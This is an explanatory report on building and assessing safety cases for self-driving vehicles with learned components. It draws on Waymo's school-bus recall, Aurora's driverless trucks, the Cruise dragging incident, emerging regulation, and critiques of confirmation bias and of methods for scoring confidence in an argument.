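Littlewood and colleagues also warn against reusing the assessor's beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one. This gives optimistic results even when the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If the same two rates apply to the new system, 1,000 demands without a failure practically rule out the higher one, and the expected rate is about 1 in 10,000. But suppose the change improved the higher rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A system with that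 rate passes 1,000 demands 37% of the time, so the tests do not rule it out, and the expected rate is 3.6 in 10,000.

### Releasing a new version in stages

A company can also limit the harm a bad version could do by starting on a small scale and using safe operation at each stage as evidence for expanding to the next. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turn this common practice into a calculation in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. As Salako and Muhammad describe the method, it gives a lower limit on the probability of operating without a failure over a finite period ahead. This claim is more modest than safety over the system's whole life, and much easier to support.

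Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the new shuttle software will never cause a collision, and has no view on how dangerous it is otherwise. In the worst case, the first trip has only a 90% chance of being safe. After 10,000 safe trips, the next 1,000 have at least a 99.6% chance of all being safe, but the next 100,000 have a guaranteed minimum of only 92.7%. These figures assume that trips are independent and conditions stay the same.

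The initial 90% is far too low for passengers, so the first trips need a human attendant or some other protection. If the makers retrain and replace the model every month and cannot argue that each version is at least as good as the last, they return to the first stage each time.

### Who has to approve an update?

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, requires vehicle manufacturers to run a software update management system. They must track software versions, check whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval, and ensure that a failed update leaves the vehicle safe. If an update affects the approval, they must go back to the approval authority. The United States has no equivalent federal approval for cars, and its regulator mainly acts when a defect appears.

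Medical regulators offer another approach. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance that lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

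A similar plan for the shuttle could allow retraining on new pictures as long as the operating domain stays the same and no group of pedestrians is missed more often than before. Fixing the limits in advance stops the makers from adjusting them to suit the results. But limits on one component would not catch a change that makes another component misbehave, as happened in Waymo's robotaxis in 2025.

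### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's recall filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains why some of its cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

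The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off. The filing does not specify whether the change involved retraining, but a retrained predictor could have the same effect. An impact analysis would have had to recheck the claim that the car stays still for a bus, even though nobody had changed the feature that made it move.

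| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known case, found by Waymo's field monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses |
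| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 cars |

Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions. It said the fixed software no longer prioritized keeping out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus. The filing also said the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, but this is weak reassurance because a child can step out from behind the bus too late for any car to stop. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one Austin case, a car drove on while a student was crossing.

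The Austin school district counted 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about software updates. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because the roll-out took until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* describes an incident on 1 December, which is stronger evidence.

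An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account. An automated car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

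Even if the specific claim for the fix was true, this car could still pass the bus. To argue that the hazard was under control, Waymo also needed evidence about every other way the hazard could arise, including mistakes by remote assistants. NHTSA had asked about the assistants' role the previous month, in the first question of its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In the same letter, NHTSA asked for the date, reason and software versions of each relevant change since March 2020, and for any changes planned in the next 120 days. A developer that keeps this record of changes for its safety case would have most of the answers ready.

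In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, though opening an inquiry does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

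The cars could have improved even if most of the incidents came after the fix. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 36 school weeks followed before the new inquiry. If the count covers the whole period and the cars met buses equally often throughout, about 80% of incidents would have come after the fix even if it had changed nothing. To calculate the incident rate, NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped buses, which its letter also requested.

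### Linking claims to monitored behaviour

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case, but 38 days passed before the company decided to deploy a fix. A dynamic assurance case is meant to shorten such delays by linking claims to measurements from operation. For school buses, the measurement could be the share of encounters in which a car moves before the stop arm retracts. If that share exceeded a preset limit, the claim would lose its support and the company would have to act, for example by keeping its cars away from school buses until it had a fix. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, and CBT News reports that the company refused.

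Denney and Pai developed this approach with an example of an aircraft that taxis autonomously, in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024). They connect safety indicators to the risk model behind the safety case, so that measurements can revise the estimated risk. A newer method, *CUBICS* (2026), keeps a separate estimate of the failure probability for each situation and updates it as evidence arrives. It uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1. In the usual version, the uncertainty after n observations is:

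uncertainty = 2 ÷ (n + 2)

If the shuttle has encountered 998 people in clear weather and 8 in fog, the uncertainty is 0.2% for clear weather but 20% for fog. A single figure for all 1,006 encounters would hide how little the makers know about fog. Retraining the detector should raise both uncertainties again, and somebody has to justify by how much.

### Hazards that nobody listed

Indicators can only track claims that somebody has already written. Clinical use of the prostate cancer system revealed that the software marked too little of the affected tissue, a hazard that a count of missed cancers would not have revealed. Finding such a hazard means revisiting far more of the argument than retraining does, because it may require new requirements, data and tests.

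Some problems appear in service because the car responds wrongly to a foreseeable hazard. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Two months later, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covered cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. One cause was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, much as it had to not blocking buses. An assessor should therefore ask for tests in which two of the car's goals conflict.

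On 30 November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Entering closed lanes resembles the fault in the construction-zone recall, so the assessor should check whether that recall's July remedy covered every way of entering a closed lane.

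Operating records can also help to estimate how many types of problem remain undiscovered. A common way to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is to divide the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If the shuttle fleet has had 40 incidents and six types have occurred only once, the estimated chance is 15%. This method assumes stable conditions, so the makers should start a new count after any update that substantially changes how the shuttle behaves.

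## What have developers of self-driving vehicles published, and how has it held up?

Waymo's recall filings describe faults in its cars, but they don't contain the argument that led the company to put those cars on the road. No major developer of commercial self-driving vehicles has published its complete safety case. What companies do publish often has a similar name:

| Document | What it contains | Can outsiders read it? |
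|---|---|---|
| Safety case framework | The claims that a developer's vehicles must satisfy, without the evidence | In part, for a few developers |
| Safety case | The claims, reasoning and evidence for one vehicle in one use | Usually only regulators and hired assessors |
| Safety report | A description of the technology, testing and management, written for the public | Yes |

Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) is a recent safety report that covers the company's organisation, vehicle and operations. NHTSA encourages such reports but does not require them. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) describes the company's framework as an "evidence-supported argument", but the public part contains only claims. Readers of such a framework can notice that a claim is missing, but they cannot check whether the claims are true.

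### Uber's framework and its successor at Aurora

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had no dedicated safety manager.

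The division published a safety case framework in July 2019. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, credit it with the first use of a safety case for self-driving cars. Their own company, Edge Case Research, had reviewed the framework before publication. Aurora, which now develops driverless trucks, bought the division in 2021 and adopted the framework. Aurora has published the top four levels. The top claim is that its vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads", and five claims support it:

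- **Proficient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- **Fail-safe:** it is acceptably safe when something breaks.
- **Continuously improving:** the company evaluates and resolves every identified issue that poses an unreasonable risk.
- **Resilient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe in case of foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- **Trustworthy:** the enterprise is trustworthy.

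Herzberg's death involved failures under the first and last of these headings, so it makes sense for the argument to cover the company as well as the car. The third claim is weaker than it looks because it covers only identified issues, and a company that searches less thoroughly will have fewer to resolve.

Safety engineers discussed Uber's version on a mailing list within days. Thomas (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, objected that it did not address the hardest problems, including what level of safety to aim for and how anyone could prove that a car had reached it. Hunter (2019) replied in the same thread that Uber had published only the first layers and that publishing them was a good step, though the supporting strategy and context were missing. Another contributor argued that the framework meant little without explicitly stating the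 environment the car would drive in.

Aurora has since dealt with the last objection by tailoring a separate safety case to each use and operational design domain. Thomas's objection still applies to the public documents, because Aurora refers to an acceptable level of performance for each launch but does not publish the figure.

### Waymo and the Open Autonomy framework

Waymo's top-level goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as someone with malicious intent gaining access to a car.

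For each class, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, which are conditions for judging whether the remaining risk is low enough. The criteria for driving behaviour have to cover five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one
- whether the car is obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the driving system is working normally or in a degraded state
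- whether the criterion judges single events or overall rates

One of Waymo's methods tests whether the car avoids collisions at least as well as a model of an attentive human driver. Two subclaims support its use in the safety case. The first is that this criterion is reasonable, and the second is that the tests give credible evidence that the car meets it. The method covers only conflicts that someone else starts while the car's system is working properly. Other methods must cover conflicts that the car creates, for example by driving past a stopped school bus.

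Waymo writes its arguments in tables instead of GSN. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases encourage people to look only for favourable evidence. To counter this, they give each argument a column for its limitations and another for counterarguments, where the team must explain why it rejected the alternatives. This is a sensible defence, but outsiders cannot see how well the team uses it, because Favarò and colleagues describe their work as a methods paper and do not present the safety case itself.

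Wagner and Carlan published the first nine levels of a framework that any developer can adapt. The top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough for its operational design domain. Three claims support it: the organisation has a sound safety culture ("Live It Right"), the system is safe by design ("Engineer It Right"), and its operation is safe ("Operate It Right"). Safety performance indicators are measurements used to track the claims in service and detect when one may be false.

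Test miles alone cannot prove a low crash rate before launch, so Wagner and Carlan propose "positive trust balance", in which a company may deploy based on testing, rigorous engineering, safety culture and a commitment to monitor the results. They warn against setting low standards at first in the expectation that updates will fix the faults. The approach still requires the public to accept uncertainty about the risk, so the size of the first fleet and the conditions for grounding it matter a great deal.

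### What the frameworks say about learned components

None of the public frameworks contains a complete argument for a neural network of the kind that AMLAS produces. They deal with learned components in different ways:

| Framework | How it deals with learned components | What outsiders still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The five top claims cover the whole vehicle and company, with no separate claim for learning | How often the learned perception system misses each kind of object |
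| Waymo | The criteria judge the driving of the whole system | Which failures come from which component |
| Open Autonomy | AMLAS patterns can support its lower-level claims, and indicators can track perception failures | What failure rate is acceptable |

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a truck whose perception system uses deep learning and whose planner learns from expert human drivers. Engineers also write fixed rules, which they call "invariants", such as stopping at red lights. These rules make the planner easier to analyse, but a rule about red lights doesn't help if the perception system misses the light.

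To test perception, specialists label recordings of real events, and engineers run new software versions on them. Aurora had never observed a person lying in a traffic lane on public roads, so it staged such scenes on test tracks and trained the system on the recordings. The company does not report how often the trained system detected people on the ground, the figure a safety case would need.

End-to-end driving systems have fewer separate components to make safety arguments about. Chen and colleagues developed a safety case template for these systems. It covers requirements, testing and the period after deployment, with prompts in each phase about people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. The researchers argue that developers cannot rely on compliance with standards alone, because this technology lacks validated standards. One of the researchers works at Wayve,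 but the template is not a published safety case for Wayve's cars.

### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Its safety report, published shortly before, described the safety case for that route as almost closed. To close a claim, engineers test the requirement behind it and attach the result. If the requirement fails, they can fix the problem or reduce the risk, or the company's Safety Review Board can accept the risk. Readers cannot tell how many claims the company closed by accepting a risk.

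The report's most striking evidence comes from simulations of fatal crashes on the route between 2018 and 2022 that involved heavy trucks with human drivers. Aurora simulated the 29 crashes in which its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and concluded that the system would have prevented all of them. Even if these were a random sample of such crashes, 29 successes would support only a claim to prevent more than about 90% of them. Simulating crashes from human driving also cannot reveal crashes that only an automated truck would cause.

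In 2024, Aurora commissioned the testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety management system, its procedures for reporting and managing risks. After two months of reviewing documents and interviewing staff, the auditors judged the system effective. They did not assess the truck's safety case. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* explains that a case needs evidence about the product, such as test results, and evidence that the company produced those results properly. The audit supports the second kind of evidence.

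Aurora's Safety Review Board, which consists of the company's own senior leaders, decided whether to launch. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*, the company shared the completed case with both NHTSA and the federal trucking regulator, as well as several Texas agencies. Sharing the case does not mean anyone approved it, and Aurora did not need federal approval to launch.

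Within weeks, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the base vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but maintained that safety did not require the observer, citing nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. A developer's partners have their own risks to consider, so they may not accept a safety case that the developer considers sufficient.

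Aurora had planned to extend its driverless operations to bad weather during 2025. By that autumn, it expected to finish validating its system for rain and heavy wind with a release in January 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. The delay is a modest sign that the company did not expand simply to meet its schedule.

Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* reports that Aurora's trucks passed 100,000 driverless miles in October 2025. Even if there were no crashes, that distance would show only that they happen less often than about once every 33,000 miles. It provides almost no evidence about the rate of deaths, for which the earlier calculation for cars required 275 million miles.

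In July 2026, Aurora introduced trucks from another manufacturer, International, with cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles (Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). If the new sensors produce different data, Aurora has to show again that its perception system works with them.

### Waymo's safety case came after its launch

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. That month it published *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), which describes its tests and how it decides that a release is ready. In March 2023 it was still developing a formal safety case, which Favarò and colleagues present as a continuation of methods that had already guided deployment. Because the methods came first, the arguments describe what staff really do, but the people writing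 them may look for reasons to justify a decision already made.

Waymo tried to reduce this danger by separating the people who wrote the case from the teams that own the test methods. Those teams then checked the text, and another reviewer looked for bias. All of them worked for Waymo, so the 2023 paper provides no evidence of outside review. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) set out the company's readiness criteria for the first time and explained that crash data collected after deployment test its predictions.

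### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo has much stronger evidence from service than any other developer. A study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because Waymo's cars were in two such crashes, compared with about 13 expected at the human rate. They were in 96% fewer vehicle-to-vehicle crashes at intersections that caused any injury, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

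Waymo later extended the comparison to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 1.4 deaths over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have a 25% chance of having none.

The comparison is also with average drivers, not careful ones. Researchers must estimate how many minor crashes by human drivers go unreported. Underreporting matters less for serious crashes, which the police usually record.

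Outsiders can check a developer's crashes more easily than its mileage. Developers must report crashes to NHTSA, but Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, point out that the public reports lack measures of exposure such as miles travelled. Waymo publishes its own mileage, but outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies without similar figures from them. Insurance data gives some support for Waymo's safety record. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers.

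These results are good evidence that Waymo's service has caused fewer injuries than average human driving would have on the same streets, but they do not establish every claim in its safety case. The cars passed stopped school buses while their overall crash record was good. The early comparison also excluded freeways, so it could not support a claim about them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its freeway service in 2026 after cars drove through construction zones at speed.

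### Cruise and the woman under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

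Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent found that the software had lost track of the woman's position and wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a side impact. Her legs were in view of one of the car's side cameras throughout, but the software did not correctly identify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

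The first claim to fail was that Cruise's car would respond safely after a collision. Pulling over is usually a good minimum-risk response because it clears the road, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. A better score for detecting pedestrians standing in the road would not have supported the assumption that nobody was under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them still after a similar crash.

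Aurora's safety report describes an "immobilization state" that keeps a truck from moving again once it has stopped completely after a crash. This would prevent a repeat of Cruise's second movement. An assessor should still ask whether the truck stops immediately after every impact or first tries to reach the shoulder.

The second failure was in the company's conduct after the crash. In meetings the next day, Cruise's staff played a video of the crash to regulators and city officials. The staff did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some of the officials from seeing it clearly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the staff had intended to deceive them.

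California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

In Aurora's framework this failure would fall under "trustworthy", and in the Open Autonomy framework under "Live It Right". Claims under these headings matter, as claims about sensors and brakes do, because regulators could not judge the technical fault properly until they knew about the dragging. They are also hard to support, because an audit can confirm that a company has a policy of openness but is weak evidence of how staff will behave the day after a serious crash.

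### Who bears the risk, and who checks the case?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, questions whether the usual definition of a safety case suits self-driving cars. The definition refers to a "given operating environment", but Koopman (2024) points out that the environment on public roads changes and that nobody can define it completely. His examples include robotaxis that hit a utility pole and an articulated bus.

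He also objects to judging safety by total risk alone, since the total can be low even when risk has shifted onto vulnerable people. Of 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department recorded, 11 were in the Tenderloin, a poor district. We can't tell from that count whether the district had a disproportionate share of incidents without knowing how much the cars drove there. His objection is still sound, and a developer can respond by setting separate limits for different groups and places. Waymo's framework partly does so by judging single events as well as overall rates.

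Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that remote assistance is essential for handling unusual situations and that companies need to take its effectiveness seriously. Remote assistants can make mistakes, as when one wrongly told a car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. Waymo's safety case covers remote assistance, so it should include evidence of how often assistants are wrong.

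Outside review of whole safety cases is becoming more common. Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, reports that it has a third party assess its framework, its arguments and the evidence for each claim. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a method that Wagner and his colleagues have applied to several developers' safety cases. Assessors trace a developer's arguments to cases that others have reviewed, including the Open Autonomy case, and then judge the quality of the evidence. Wagner helped write the Open Autonomy framework, so an assessor with a different background might notice gaps that his method shares with it.

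Other developers disclose much less. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 without publishing a safety case or a framework. Aurora says in *Guiding the Industry* that it was for years the only company to have published its own framework. It also helped write an industry guide to safety cases, which may make them more consistent but does not require anyone to publish one.

### Where a safety case is a legal duty

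UN Regulation 185 creates the clearest duty by making a safety case part of vehicle approval in countries that apply it. The regulation dates from June 2026 and was not yet in force in early December, because new UN regulations take effect only after at least six months' notice.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it leaves the details of authorisation to later regulations. The government's code of practice for trials already asks for a safety case. California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed rules in April 2025 that would require a safety case from companies that want to test or deploy driverless vehicles. China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard in February 2026 that includes a similar requirement.

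Claims Journal reports that the US federal regulator, NHTSA, plans instead to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. It hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. Jonathan Morrison, its head, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. Fixed tests would provide that certainty and be easier for outsiders to check. But they cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test, and few people would have thought to test whether a car drives off with a person underneath it.

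Even where a safety case is compulsory, the public may never see it. Britain is unusual in asking organisations, through its code for trials, to publish a version that the public can read.

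## Can a structured argument justify deep learning in a safety-critical role at all?

Governments are starting to require safety cases for self-driving vehicles, but safety engineers still disagree about whether such arguments work. Some objections apply to safety cases for any machine. People arguing that a system is safe may overlook signs that it isn't, nobody has shown that safety cases prevent accidents, and there is no proven way to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Other objections concern deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Nobody can fully specify or understand such a network, and a single network may now replace all the components that a safety case used to treat separately.

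### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that must show that its system is safe has a reason to collect favourable results and explain away the others. The best-known critic of safety cases on this ground is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In a mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae recalled her also suggesting that regulators who read a safety case adopt its writers' mindset instead of challenging them. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that the bias may be impossible to eliminate.

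The standard example of a failed safety case is that of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after fuel reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. BAE Systems, which prepared most of the safety case, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard, and did not tell its customer how much remained unfinished. The Ministry of Defence's project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

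The Nimrod inquiry found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the crews and engineers who knew the aircraft best had no part in the safety case, and few knew it existed. A high test score could encourage the same complacency about a neural network.

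The Nimrod accident is only partly evidence against safety cases, because the earlier system had also missed the danger for decades. The aircraft's design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and military aircraft did not need a safety case until 2002. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", to remind people to manage risk rather than assume safety.

The bias may not be limited to safety cases either. In reply to Rae, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs in the United States don't suffer from it "in spades". A message in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports no difference in how assessors work under the two systems. These are personal impressions, but someone checking a design against a standard could plausibly want it to pass too.

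### Searching for reasons to doubt

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, tries to counter the bias by making the search for defeaters part of writing the case. Chen and colleagues list the five kinds of step that it allows in an argument, illustrated here with the airport shuttle:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Concretion: make a vague claim specific | "Safe near pedestrians" becomes "stops before touching anyone on the crossing" |
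| Substitution: replace a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | A claim about the shuttle's detector becomes a claim about an identical copy on a test bench |
| Decomposition: split a claim into parts | Stopping depends on the detector, the controller and the brakes |
| Calculation: derive a claim from numbers | The shuttle's speed and braking rate give its stopping distance |
| Evidence incorporation: connect a claim to a result | Measured stops support the figure for the brakes |

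A side claim justifies each step, and the team must refute every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement.

The method also draws on confirmation theory, which asks how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. A simple measure is:

strength of evidence = (chance of this result if the claim is true) ÷ (chance of this result if the claim is false)

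Suppose the claim is that the shuttle's detector does not rely on high-visibility jackets. A test on staff in jackets would not support this claim, because a sound detector and a jacket-dependent one might each have a 95% chance of passing, a ratio of 1. On photographs of people without jackets, the chances might be 90% and 3%, a ratio of 30. Calculating this ratio before testing gives a team a reason to choose the tests most likely to prove its claim wrong.

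This reply to the charge of bias is good but incomplete. Chen and colleagues count the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among the method's unsolved problems. The Nimrod team already had the fatal hazard on its list, so it did not need a better search. Someone also needs the authority to block a release while a serious defeater remains open. An assessor could check the search by planting known flaws in a copy of the argument and counting how many the reviewers find.

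Indefeasible confidence is also a very high standard for perception on open roads, where an encounter with an unusual pedestrian may provide new information that overturns the claim. A team is more likely to meet the standard for a narrower claim, such as one about a fenced route.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) say the evidence that safety cases improve safety is poor. Their view carries weight because all three work at the University of York, where GSN began. The main investigation they found, published by Rinehart in 2017, relied on interviews and on a literature with few systematic studies. They describe reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

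*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who generally found assurance cases useful for communicating about safety. However, people who have spent years on a practice may overrate it, and better communication does not necessarily reduce accidents.

A safety case takes money and time from other safety work, so it needs to do more good than that work would have. It could even do harm. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* warns of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

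The main alternative is a prescriptive standard, which tells developers in detail what to build and test. Such standards do no better on the same evidence because, as Habli and colleagues point out, nobody has answered the question for most safety activities. Britain moved away from prescription after a committee in the 1970s found that detailed rules encouraged unthinking compliance and were often out of date by the time they took effect. That decision was also based on reasoned judgement rather than a measured comparison of accident rates.

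Such a comparison would be very hard. If plants under one system had one major accident per 1,000 plant-years and another system halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 50,000 plant-years under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 plants in each group, the study would take about 250 years. Smaller experiments are more realistic. Researchers could give matched teams the same design with known hazards hidden in it, ask some teams to write a safety case and others to follow a standard, and count the hazards each team finds.

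The lack of evidence is a problem for every safety case, whether or not the system contains a neural network. But prescriptive standards are a weaker alternative to safety cases for deep learning than for pressure vessels or wiring, because they need rules that engineers already know to work.

### Can confidence be calculated?

An assessor must decide whether a safety case is convincing enough, and a numerical confidence score would make that decision easier to defend. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve ways to calculate one. For nine of them, they found examples in which the result was implausible. They could not build fair counterexamples for the other three, two of which had no worked example to reproduce.

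In one technique, an analyst divides each opinion about the evidence into sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Formulas combine these opinions into a verdict on the whole argument. Graydon and Holloway's counterexample is a system with 21 hazards, where formal verification supports the claim that 20 have been eliminated. Each verification result gets a sufficiency of 0.8. They then lowered this to 0.05 for one hazard, as if its proof were almost worthless. Finally, they relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it.

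| Version of the argument | Sufficiency | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| The same, with 19 hazards merged into one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

The technique accepts the second version and rejects the third, although they describe the same system. The second version's result is alarming in itself, because an almost unsupported hazard barely lowers the score. A plain average shows how this can happen. Nineteen scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 average 0.76, but merging the nineteen into a single 0.8 lowers the average to 0.43.

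Adding up accident rates avoids this fault, because the rate for a merged hazard is the sum of the rates for its parts. The risk budget for the stopped-car example therefore stays the same however finely the team divides the hazards. But some doubts, such as whether the hazard list is complete, have no measurable rate. In another technique, cutting confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

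The evidence for these techniques was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments, but the researchers used the same answers to calibrate the technique and to test it. Of 21 safety experts who watched a presentation about another technique, 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate.

Graydon and Holloway leave open whether sound measurement is possible. They suggest checking whether different analysts get similar scores, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. The subjective logic in CUBICS divides opinions in a similar way, but it is easier to defend there because each opinion is about a single failure rate and can be corrected by new observations.

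Until a technique passes such checks, an assessor should ask for a list of unresolved defeaters and not accept a score in its place. This applies to any safety case, but learned components need particular care because so much of their evidence is numerical. A reader can easily mistake 95% statistical confidence in a test result for 95% confidence that the vehicle is safe.

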